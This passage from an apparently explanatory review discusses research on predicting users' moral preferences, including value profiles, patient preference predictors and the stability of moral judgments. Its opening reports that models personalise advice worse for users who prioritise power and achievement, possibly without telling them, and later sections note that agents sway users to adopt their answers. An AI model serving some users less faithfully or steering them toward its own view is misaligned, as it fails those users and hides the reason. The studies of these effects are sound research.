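Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a similar bias in the advice their models gave. Whichever method they used, personalisation worked best for users who prioritised concern for others and worst for those who prioritised power, status and achievement. They suspect that the second group's priorities conflict with the models' cautious and prosocial tendencies. An assistant with this bias would serve ambitious users less faithfully than kinder ones, possibly without the ambitious users ever learning the reason.

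Language models also tend to be overconfident. In the kidney study, people went against the majority's choice 17% of the time, but the models Dickerson and colleagues tested did so in only 0.2% to 6% of their answers. If a builder treated these answers as probabilities and forecast the majority choice with 99% confidence, when people make it 83% of the time, the average log loss would be 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from forecasting 50% every time. A forecast of 83% would score 0.46. The researchers found that fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions often improved both the models' accuracy and their expression of indecision, though it didn't fully reproduce human uncertainty.

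The wording of the request can also matter. Reversing the order of the two patients changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in 5 of 14 pairs, but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured a related instability by having 15 models answer each question in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times as each of 100 invented characters. Repeated answers typically varied by about 0.01 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for the steadiest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 0.3 points for the least steady ones.

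Model family explained nearly all of this difference, so a builder can reduce the instability by choosing another model. However, the characters were fictional, so there were no correct answers to check the predictions against. A consistent model could make the same wrong prediction every time, and a builder could detect this only by comparing its predictions with the user's own answers.

### Readability against accuracy

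The main advantage of a value profile, like that of a questionnaire score, is that the person it describes can read it and object to it. On the three datasets with human raters, using Sorensen and colleagues' profiles instead of demonstrations lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2 percentage points. That loss seems acceptable because the user can correct the profile.

How useful a profile is for prediction depends on the model that writes it. The figures above come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest encoder in the study. On DICES, profiles from two smaller models made predictions worse than using no information about the user. Accuracy fell from 71.8% to 71.5% with the smaller of the two and to 69.9% with the larger, and log loss rose in both cases. Users might still have found these profiles plausible.

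Fluent profiles can also contradict themselves. One of the two DICES cluster profiles describes people who are sensitive to harm "even if unintentional" but also says they put intention before impact. The other profile, meant to describe the opposite kind of person, also says they put intention first, so this trait can't distinguish the two groups. The encoder was told that speculation was welcome, which probably encouraged such padding.

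Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the profiles were interpretable by giving a language model two profiles and two sets of predictions and asking it to match them. It matched them correctly between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that the decoder responds to a profile in a common-sense way, but not that the profile is true of the person, because a false profile would also push the predictions in a sensible-looking direction. The people who provided the ratings never saw their own profiles.

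Other ways of shortening a person's history have had mixed results. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins (2026)* cites one study in which summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy, and another in which a summary of survey answers did worse than the full record. Accuracy may depend more on what a summary leaves out than on its length.

If an assistant predicts from the demonstrations and only shows the user the profile, correcting the profile won't change its decisions. A user could delete a line about following rules, but the predictions would still come from the old answers. A builder who wants to keep both could give the model the profile and the demonstrations together, instruct it to follow the profile where they conflict, and check on held-out answers whether users' edits improve the predictions. This is worth trying because Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people's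 corrections improved a model of their moral weights.

A readable profile is also more sensitive than a list of answers, since anyone who obtains it can understand it at once. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that a profile that helps an assistant give fitting advice could also help someone write a message to persuade that particular user. They recommend informed consent that the user can withdraw. Shared cluster profiles reveal less about any one person, and on DICES and OpinionQA, eight such profiles predicted at least as well as individual ones.

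In principle, a written profile is also the easiest kind to use in a new domain. A weight on years of dialysis can't be used in a post office, but "gives priority to people who have waited longest" can be used both there and in kidney allocation. Sorensen and colleagues prompted their encoder for general beliefs like this, but they tested each profile only on other questions from the dataset it came from. Testing both the profiles and the raw answers in a new domain would show whether putting the answers into general terms helps, or whether the encoder has only inferred principles the person doesn't hold.

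## Predicting treatment choices for patients who cannot decide

None of the studies so far compared a profile with someone who knows the user well. Medicine allows that comparison, because doctors routinely ask relatives what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no advance directive recording which treatments she would accept, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

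In many countries, a relative or other surrogate who decides for a patient should follow a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she could, and the claim is that the right decision is the one she would have made. Software could help only with the factual question.

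### How well relatives predict

Surrogates misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). Earp and colleagues say surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025) puts a typical caregiver's accuracy at 50%, the same as random guessing.

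Some of this difference may come from the choice of cases. Most people would probably accept a simple treatment for a curable infection, so a relative could predict that without knowing much about the patient, and surrogates would score high in a study with many such cases. Surrogates' measured accuracy matters because software that is right 70% of the time looks far better than a relative who scores 50%, but barely better than one who scores 67%. A fair comparison would test both on the same questions about the same patients.

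In real decisions, some surrogates don't try to predict what the patient would choose. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence their recommendations.

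### Predicting from people like the patient

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey a large number of people about which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and record characteristics such as age, education and religion. A statistical model trained on this data would use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that the patient would want a particular treatment. If most young women with a background like S's would refuse tube feeding in her condition, the model would predict that S would refuse it too.

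Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first machine-learning version, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, similar to or slightly better than typical estimates for surrogates.

Critics object that a model like this uses the wrong kind of data. Suppose S had told friends for years that she would want every possible chance of recovery. A model based only on age and background would make the same prediction for her as for a woman of the same age and background who had always said the opposite. The strongest version of the objection is that a decision made for S should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that she considered or would have considered. Her age group's average opinion is probably not among them, even if it matches hers.

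The objection applies less clearly to the original proposal than to a purely demographic model. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, Rid and Wendler also wanted the survey to cover people's general attitudes, values and relevant experiences. A model that used this information about S would still learn from other people how values relate to treatment choices, but it would apply that pattern to her own values. The practical difficulty is that S can no longer complete the survey.

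### Predicting from the patient's own records

Earp and colleagues responded to the objection by proposing a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. They would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on text by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. While still well, the patient could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments or make a series of choices that trade one consideration against another. If there were too little of this material, relatives could supply information. The model could also start from population data and then adjust to the individual, which would make it a hybrid profile.

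Besides predicting the patient's preferred treatment, the P4 would estimate how strongly they held that preference, how certain they were, and how they wanted others to make the decision, for instance how much say their family should have. Builders could give medical records more influence than shopping history by training the model on the records more times.

Earp and colleagues expect this to work partly because language models can already predict film ratings and survey answers from other information about a person, though they admit that going from films to decisions about life and death is "no small leap". *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites the Swiss model as an early success for something like a P4. But that model was trained on a population survey, and its developers present it as a patient preference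 predictor, so its 70.6% is better evidence for Rid and Wendler's approach than for personalisation.

### Tests with individual choices

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* comes closer to testing predictions from personal data. The researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of a patient's choices between treatments and asked it to predict further choices. It was right 70.5% of the time in one experiment and 69.9% in another. When they varied the sample size, accuracy rose from 53% with five choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the treatments differed more obviously, so here too the score depends on how many easy questions the test contains.

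The held-out questions involved the same kind of choice as the examples. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), a follow-up on individual differences, reports that the patients' preferences were also fairly uniform. A baseline with no information about the patient might therefore have scored well too. The follow-up concludes that language models can also predict the choices of patients whose preferences differ, though the results can depend on the prompt's wording. GPT-4 rated its confidence at 75.6 after one example and about 79 after five, which suggests its stated confidence is a poor guide to how much it has learned about someone.

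In the kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, language models made little use of a person's earlier choices, which is a reason for caution about this method. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples per person predicted 82% of that person's other choices, or 76% when people could also answer that they were undecided, so the examples did contain enough information.

A more widely cited figure comes from Park and colleagues, who used interviews lasting about two hours to simulate 1,052 people with language models. Earp and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that a medical version with "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates. However, the 85% is a proportion of people's own consistency when they retook the survey two weeks later:

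$$\text{reported score} = \frac{\text{share of answers the simulation matches}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats}}$$

If people repeated 80% of their answers when asked again, a reported score of 85% would mean that the simulation matched 68% of their answers. Dividing by consistency is reasonable, since we can't expect a model to predict people better than they predict themselves, but a researcher would have to divide a surrogate's raw accuracy by the patient's consistency too before comparing the two scores.

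### Training an agent as a proxy

Sim and colleagues tested a proxy with people who could respond to its decisions. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained an agent to decide whether doctors should try to restart their heart. They chose the activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how much pain and how much expense they would accept in return for a longer life.

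Participants then considered five scenarios, starting with a treatable infection and ending with a patient who has weeks to live and whose family disagrees. For each, they made their own choice and explained it before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasoning. They then said whether they agreed and gave the agent feedback. The agent was GPT-4o, which was "trained" by adding the participant's latest answers to the next prompt.

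The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project cites an 86.7% agreement rate for an early prototype, with participants saying they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases. But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. Its recommendation matched the participant's own choice in 56 cases, or 74.7%.

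The lower figure is the better measure of prediction because a patient who has lost capacity can't read the agent's reasoning and change their mind. In nine of the 19 cases where the agent contradicted a participant, the participant sided with the agent. The agent may have reminded them of something they cared about, or they may have been persuaded by a fluent argument. Giving some participants equally fluent reasoning for the opposite recommendation would help to distinguish these explanations.

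Sim and colleagues published every choice, which makes it possible to work out how well some much simpler methods would have done.

| Prediction | All five scenarios | Scenarios 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's recommendation | 56 of 75 (75%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |
| The majority's answer to each scenario | 53 of 75 (71%) | 41 of 60 (68%) |
| The person's own answer to the previous scenario | – | 43 of 60 (72%) |

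Predicting the majority's answer for everyone is a baseline that uses no information about the individual. Its score is slightly inflated here because the majority was calculated from the same 15 people's answers. The agent predicted only three more choices correctly than this baseline, and one more than repeating each person's last answer. With so few people, the agent could be considerably better or worse than either method, and its 86.7% accuracy doesn't show that it had learned its users' values.

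The workshops are more informative about static ratings, in which someone scores their values once, outside any particular situation. Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one setting as they worked through the scenarios. One reduced their tolerance of both pain and expense from 5 to 1 after imagining long dependence in a nursing home. The activities people valued were fairly stable, but their goals of care and the trade-offs they would accept were not. Participants said details of the scenario influenced 57 of their 75 choices.

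This supports learning from a person's reasoning about varied dilemmas, as the Singapore project proposes. The project plans to record how the importance a person gives to comfort, independence, long life and sparing others a burden changes with the situation. The workshops could not show whether such a profile predicts better than static ratings, because every participant supplied both. A direct test would give one predictor the ratings and another the reasoning, then compare their predictions on dilemmas unlike those used in training.

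### Does using someone's own data respect their autonomy?

Earp and colleagues (2024) argue that a P4 would respect a patient's former autonomy better than a population model because it would draw on the patient's own values. But personal data doesn't always express values. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. The model uses the patient's own takeaway orders just as it would use their age or postcode. The autonomy argument therefore depends more on whether the patient would recognise the information as a reason than on whether it came from their own data.

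Even a prediction from stated values depends partly on data from other people. A model given S's remarks about hating being dependent still has to learn how such remarks relate to decisions about feeding tubes, and it learns this mostly from text by others. The hierarchical models in the Moral Machine studies also combined personal and group evidence. The two kinds of predictor therefore differ only in how much they rely on group patterns, and a critic who rejects all such reliance would have to reject both.

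In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) object that a digital twin would not grasp the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a husband correctly reports that his wife would refuse a treatment, because she told him so last month, doctors don't usually ask whether he fully appreciates her reasons. This is a good reply about the use of evidence, but the example is easy because the wife had stated her decision. A P4 would mostly be useful for patients who have not stated theirs.

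The philosopher Marco Annoni holds that respecting autonomy means following a decision the patient made through some act of self-determination, and that a correct guess about their preferences is not enough. On this view, more accurate software wouldn't help. The opposing view is that a well-founded guess is the closest available substitute when the patient has made no decision. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that predictors may be valuable to clinicians even under a very strong version of the objection to impersonal information.

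Consent could settle part of the dispute. A patient might be happy for a model to read their medical records but not their old social media posts, or might prefer a population survey to either. If they chose the survey in advance, using it would arguably respect their autonomy, even though it contains nothing they wrote. Earp and colleagues accept that patients should be able to refuse particular sources or the whole system. They leave open what to do when a patient never expressed a view, which will be common among people who left no directive.

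They discuss having a P4 draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. The approved document would be the person's own decision, which should satisfy even Annoni. But people in the workshops often came to agree with an agent after reading its reasoning, so people may also approve a draft they wouldn't have written.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani's main argument is that the P4 isn't useful, whether or not the patient's records contain information that bears directly on the decision. If they do, relatives should read that information for themselves. If they don't, the P4 will fill the gap with patterns from its general training and present the result as personal, which may mislead a distressed family.

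Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is brain damaged after a car crash and will be paralysed if she survives. Suppose Alice wrote to a friend last month that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and kept on a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but its prediction would not show that the remark was recent and part of a serious conversation. Now suppose Alice spent most of her life in a church that opposes withdrawing treatment, and recently told one friend that she had doubts. Her records would contain many statements of the old view and few of the new one, so a P4 fine-tuned on them would probably reflect the old one.

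Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever instead of a P4. It would search the patient's records and show relatives the relevant statements word for word, with dates and sources, grouped by whether they support or oppose treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh them. However, the search could compromise privacy by revealing an affair or a friend's secrets along with the patient's wishes.

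The dilemma leaves out a common kind of evidence. Someone's records may contain hundreds of remarks and choices that are each only weak evidence about the decision. The kidney models predicted well from evidence like this, and few relatives could have done the same by reading 230 comparisons. A P4 might also combine weak evidence in this way, but nobody has shown that fine-tuning on emails does so, and Marchegiani is right that a family could not tell from the output whether it had.

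Retrieval also requires interpretation. In Marchegiani's example, the system lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and her remark that faith is a big part of who she is as evidence for it. Both are guesses, and many donors and believers would disagree with them. The advantage of retrieval is that a family can see these guesses and reject them.

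The two proposals are also easy to combine. A system could retrieve the relevant passages, give them and their dates to a language model, and show the family both the prediction and the passages. It could then repeat the prediction without the patient's records. If the answer and its probability stayed the same, the family would know the records had added nothing to the prediction.

### Feasibility and the alternatives

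In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin argues that generating text in a patient's style is a different task from predicting their medical choices. Sharadin also argues that irrelevant changes to a prompt, such as making it more polite, often change a model's answer substantially, so there may be no single output that counts as the model's prediction. Earp and colleagues reply that people are sensitive to wording too, that developers can average over several prompts, and that the only way to find out whether a P4 works is to build one and test it. This is a reasonable case for research, but it doesn't justify using a P4 on patients yet.

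Several critics would prefer to spend the money on advance directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of encouraging people to write them have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. In 2024 they thought a P4 would be useful if it were somewhat more accurate than surrogates. By 2026 they conceded that the strongest case for a P4 requires it to be significantly more accurate, though they think one that only matched surrogates could still help patients who have nobody to speak for them.

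Proving any improvement will be hard because researchers usually cannot check what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. They can ask healthy people about hypothetical illnesses, but hypothetical choices often differ from real ones. Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover, although a serious illness may change what someone wants. *Patient preference predictors revisited* adds that existing models ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, all of which matter in intensive care after a brain injury.

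Researchers have not settled what counts as a correct prediction. Earp and colleagues now say that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen otherwise, as when someone would refuse intravenous medicine only because of a morbid fear of needles. But the tests all score predictions against the choices people make, so a P4 that was right by this standard to override the fear would be marked wrong. Somebody would also have to decide which fears express a person's values and which obstruct them, which is not a purely descriptive task.

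### From treatment choices to other moral preferences

Treatment choices overlap only partly with the decisions an everyday assistant would make. They mostly concern the patient's own pain, independence and length of life. Some also involve moral considerations, as when someone refuses treatment for religious reasons or to spare their family the expense. Refusing treatment to protect one's family might be evidence of how a person treats others in general, but, as in the kidney interviews, people can make the same choice for quite different reasons, such as a dread of hospitals.

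Earp and colleagues expect a P4 to infer "the underlying structure" of someone's preferences and apply it across many situations. If they are right, a model trained on a person's emails and medical choices should also predict whether that person would pay a carbon contribution. None of the tests here covered such different kinds of decision. GPT-4 predicted treatment choices from other treatment choices, and workshop participants answered the same question about resuscitation in all five scenarios. Even so, predicting that participants would repeat their previous answer was wrong 28% of the time, so the circumstances often mattered more than any fixed attitude to resuscitation.

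## Keeping a profile current and deciding when to ask

An assistant can record its user's answers correctly and still make the wrong decision a month later. The user may have changed their mind, or may never have had a settled view and could easily have given the opposite answer. The form of the question can also matter, since people sometimes judge an option differently when they see it beside another than when they see it alone.

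When a user changes their mind, the assistant should replace the old answers. But if the user never had a settled view, it should keep all the answers and be less confident.

### Repeating the kidney questions

Response instability is how often a person answers the same question differently when asked again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* first measured it for kidney choices, in 2024 studies whose data Cousins and colleagues later reanalysed. The original researchers repeated six pairs of patients in every session and shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that people were less likely to recognise the pairs.

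People gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, but 86% to 88% of the time on the pairs that divided people in the second study. Only 5 of that study's 52 participants never changed an answer.

Carelessness probably wasn't the main cause of the inconsistent answers. People were asked to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair). They were least consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

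The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on about 74%. The comparison is uneven because the same-person models each used one session, while the different-person models used all of each person's sessions, and models fitted to less data are less stable. Even for simulated participants who applied one rule perfectly, models from two sessions agreed on only about 88% of pairs.

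### Response stability and model stability

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 recruits, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart, and each had 60 comparisons, including six repeated pairs that appeared twice. In the easiest of these pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, four favoured each.

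The researchers defined response stability for each person and pair as

$$RS = \frac{\text{times the person chose their more frequent answer}}{\text{times the person saw the pair}}$$

Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times has a stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% and was lowest on the easiest pairs.

An instability of 20% is roughly halfway between perfect consistency and coin tossing. A person who tossed a coin for all ten answers would average about 62% stability, or 38% instability, because they would usually get more of one result than the other by luck. If someone has an 80% chance of choosing A each time, two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

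Model stability covers the whole pattern of someone's choices. The researchers fitted the usual logistic model to each session and compared two sessions' predictions on 10,000 random pairs:

$$MS = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 85% of pairs and 50% is expected by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew.

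People with steady answers usually had steady models too (correlation 0.65). Keswani and colleagues split both measures at the median, which produced four groups.

| | Steadier models | Less steady models |
|---|---|---|
| **Steadier answers** | 147 people, who relied more and more on their most important feature | 49 people, who did the same but started with more complicated models |
| **Less steady answers** | 55 people, who used many features and changed little | 153 people, who used many features and kept changing their importance |

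### How inconsistency limits accuracy

If a user answers a question one way 80% of the time and the other way 20% of the time, seemingly at random, no profile can predict more than 80% of those answers in the long run. The best possible log loss is 0.50, which a profile achieves by giving the more common answer a probability of 80%.

Suppose half the questions in a test are like the easy repeated pairs in the 2024 study, with a stability of about 99%, and half are like the divisive ones, at about 87%. The highest attainable accuracy is then 93%. Cousins and colleagues' linear model scored 89% on data from that study, so under this assumption even a perfect model of the person could add only four points. The real mix of questions was different, but a similar limit may help explain why more elaborate models gained so little.

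Keswani and colleagues found that prediction errors were concentrated among inconsistent people. One of their methods trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was only five points for a single GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

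The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the group that was unsteady on both measures, errors rose significantly over time in three of the four tests. When models were trained on the first session, the published coefficients imply that this group's errors rose by roughly four percentage points over the next four sessions, compared with two points for the steadiest group.

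Most of the gap between these groups was there from the start, so during the study's week or so, outdated profiles were a smaller problem than inconsistent answers and the difficulty of modelling people who consider many features. Larger changes might appear over months or years.

### A change of mind or random variation

Suppose two users each answer the same question ten times:

- First user: A A A A A A B B B B
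- Second user: A B A A B A B A A B

Both users have a response stability of 60%. The first seems to have changed their mind, and an assistant that always predicted the previous answer would be right eight times out of nine. The same method would be right only twice for the second user, and always predicting A would work better.

Few real users will answer a question ten times, so Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in people's fitted models instead. They measured a model's complexity by its entropy:

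$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_k s_k \ln s_k$$

where $s_k$ is feature $k$'s share of the total importance. A model that uses one feature has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all eight equally has an entropy of 2.08. Entropy fell from session to session in the two groups with steady answers, which means that their reasoning became simpler. In the group that was unsteady on both measures, entropy stayed high while the importance of individual features kept shifting. These people also decided faster than those with unsteady answers but steady models, so some of their variation may have been random.

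Even a clear pattern doesn't show which version of the person an assistant should follow. Someone whose reasoning became simpler may have been tired, since each session took about 22 minutes, or may have worked out, after many comparisons, what mattered to them. Their later choices could be identical either way, but they would probably disown them if they had been tired and endorse them if they had worked out what mattered. A person whose weights keep shifting may have no settled view, or may believe that every case deserves fresh thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that builders need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

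They also argue that instability is more than random noise because it rises with the difficulty of the question. That evidence is weak, because the logistic model predicts the same link for someone whose weights never change. In the earlier kidney example, a user with fixed weights had a 60% chance of choosing patient A, so they would still choose patient B 40% of the time.

In a more direct test, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rated them again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. In a third round, people who had reversed a judgment were more likely to reverse again, although a change made for good reasons ought to last. Only about 19% of the reversals came from people who said they had changed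 their mind after thinking or talking about a dilemma.

When a user contradicts an old answer once, an assistant should usually treat the contradiction as noise. It can also ask whether they have changed their mind, but it should check the user's explanation against later choices. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the people with the steadiest answers showed the largest gap between the importance they said they gave each feature and its importance in the model fitted to them. They relied on few features but reported using more.

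### When the form of the question changes the answer

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 719 people in total. The experiments compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two together. The reversal also happened when the same people did both tasks.

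A second reversal involved matching, in which people typically supply the number that would make two options equally good or bad. The direct killing came out as the better act more often in matching than when people chose between the acts or rated them. Matching probably draws attention to the number of lives saved.

For a profile, it matters whether a framing effect occurs within one person. If two groups respond differently to two wordings of a question, their averages don't show how many individuals would have changed their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar argument in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, which tested four kinds of framing effect on the same people.

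These reversals make it harder to compare questionnaire answers with choices. In the Clearer Thinking study, people rated scenarios one at a time, while participants in the kidney studies saw pairs. If a user's ratings and choices disagree, the cause may be the change in format rather than a mistake or a change of mind. A builder who wants to detect change has to repeat the question in its original form.

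The reversals also suggest asking users questions in the same form as the decisions the assistant will face. A carbon contribution usually appears alone, as a box to tick, so a yes-or-no question is more informative than a choice between two charities. When the assistant later asks for permission, the wording and layout of its request can also affect the user's answer.

### Are theory-based scores steadier?

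A general moral outlook might last longer than weights fitted to kidney choices. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) collected retest correlations for two theory-based questionnaires and compared them with those for the dilemmas. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept the same position relative to one another.

| What people answered | Time between tests | Retest correlations |
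|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, students | 37 days | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, older sample | One month | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, panel survey | 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Morality-as-cooperation questionnaire | One month | 0.66 to 0.87 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 6 to 8 days | 0.58 to 0.74 |

Rehren had expected the dilemmas to be less stable, but concluded that all three performed similarly. In the panel survey, about 16% of answers to the moral statements crossed the midpoint over two and a half years, only slightly more than the 14% of answers to the dilemmas that did so over a week. The people and questions were different, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that much of the change is noise that appears immediately. Even a major event may leave such scores unchanged. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic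 Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement of Moral Foundations* reports that result from a study that retested people in spring 2020.

Moral types are less steady than the scores behind them. If a bell-shaped score has a retest correlation of $r$, the share of people who move to the other side of the median is

$$\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

If a score with a retest correlation of $r = 0.7$ is split at the median, about 25% of people would change sides when retested. Ethics Position Theory sorts people into types by splitting two nearly uncorrelated scores, idealism and relativism. If each had a retest correlation of 0.7, 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of people would keep the same type and 44% would get a new one.

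These figures don't establish that theory-based scores are steadier than fitted weights. The kidney studies report how often two models make the same prediction, which can be high just because almost everyone favours the patient with more years to gain. A retest correlation measures whether people keep their position relative to others. A fair comparison would require giving the same people both the questionnaire and the choices twice, and calculating the same statistic for each. Stability also has little value without predictive power, since a user's date of birth never changes but is a poor guide to whether they would give up a place in a queue.

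### When to ask again

Repeating every question would waste the user's time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* suggests that one session can be enough if people are likely to have a clear preference, or if 80% to 90% stability is acceptable for the purpose. It recommends repeating questions that are difficult and have serious consequences.

An adaptive method that looks for near-ties tends to pick difficult questions and so collect the least reliable answers. A builder could repeat a few of these questions on another day before relying on the answers.

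After that, the assistant can use the user's corrections to tell when the profile needs checking. Suppose it has made ten decisions, each with an 80% forecast that the user would approve. If the forecasts are right, the user will object to three or more about 32% of the time, so three objections are little reason for concern. Five or more objections would happen only about 3% of the time, so after five the assistant should repeat some of its original questions and ask the user what has changed.

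Keswani and colleagues describe two ways to update a model. Giving recent choices more weight works for a real change of mind, while methods designed to tolerate noisy answers work better for random variation. Weighting recent choices can make the profile worse if the user's answers are merely noisy. For example, if each answer counts for 95% as much as the one after it, the whole history never carries more weight than 20 new answers, and the kidney models used more than 200 per person. Exosoul's stored dispositions would need a similar decision, because a contradictory answer could mean either that an entry should be replaced or that its description is missing a condition.

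### When to act and when to defer

A simple rule compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of an interruption. Let $p$ be the probability that the user would approve of an action, $L$ the cost of taking it wrongly, and $a$ the cost of asking. The assistant should act without asking only if

$$(1-p)L < a \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > 1-\frac{a}{L}$$

Suppose an interruption causes one unit of annoyance. If wrongly paying a small carbon contribution causes five units, the assistant can pay it without asking when $p$ is above 80%. If wrongly giving up a slot at a public office causes 50, $p$ must be above 98%. The rule depends on well-calibrated probabilities, which an untrained chatbot may not provide.

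It is also limited by the user's own consistency. If someone has no settled preference and would give up the slot on 80% of occasions, with no pattern the assistant can find, more questions will never bring $p$ to 98%. The assistant should then leave the decision to the user each time, or invite them to set a rule, such as "offer my place unless I have another appointment within the hour".

### Overtrust in co-designed agents

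Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, gives a reason for caution about letting users decide when an agent knows them well enough to act alone. Twelve people in the UK helped to design agents that would represent their preferences about home energy. A language model wrote a description of each person from a survey of their values, personality and home. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, answered three test scenarios and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, the researcher revised the description and ran the test again.

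Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell then gave people and agents new scenarios separately. Their agreement on whether to support or oppose the proposals ranged from complete to almost none. The agents expressed strong views more often than people did and never chose "neither", although people sometimes did. They matched people best where most participants agreed with one another, but a baseline that used no information about the individual would also do well in those cases.

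The agents did badly on a proposal to slow electric-car charging when little renewable power was available. The interviews hadn't covered electric cars. Whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the restriction and the person opposed it. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents focused on benefits to the electricity grid.

Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine". Participants mostly saw agents that already matched them or had just been corrected, and they didn't see the results on the new scenarios. They may also have accepted general, flattering descriptions as personal, and valued the agents more because they had helped make them. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and adopted it, as people did in the Singapore workshops on resuscitation. Agreement can therefore increase because users change their answers to match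 the agent's.

The study had only 12 participants, so it can't show how common overtrust is. Some mismatches may also reflect people's own inconsistency, especially on an unfamiliar subject. But inconsistency explains the agents' shared tendencies less well, and no participant could have noticed those tendencies by looking at one agent.

Fell suggests warning users about an agent's limits, presenting it as a well-informed adviser, and restricting its actions to areas where it has demonstrably matched the user's judgments. To measure how well it matches, the agent should record its prediction before the user answers and keep it hidden until then.

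### What people want to delegate

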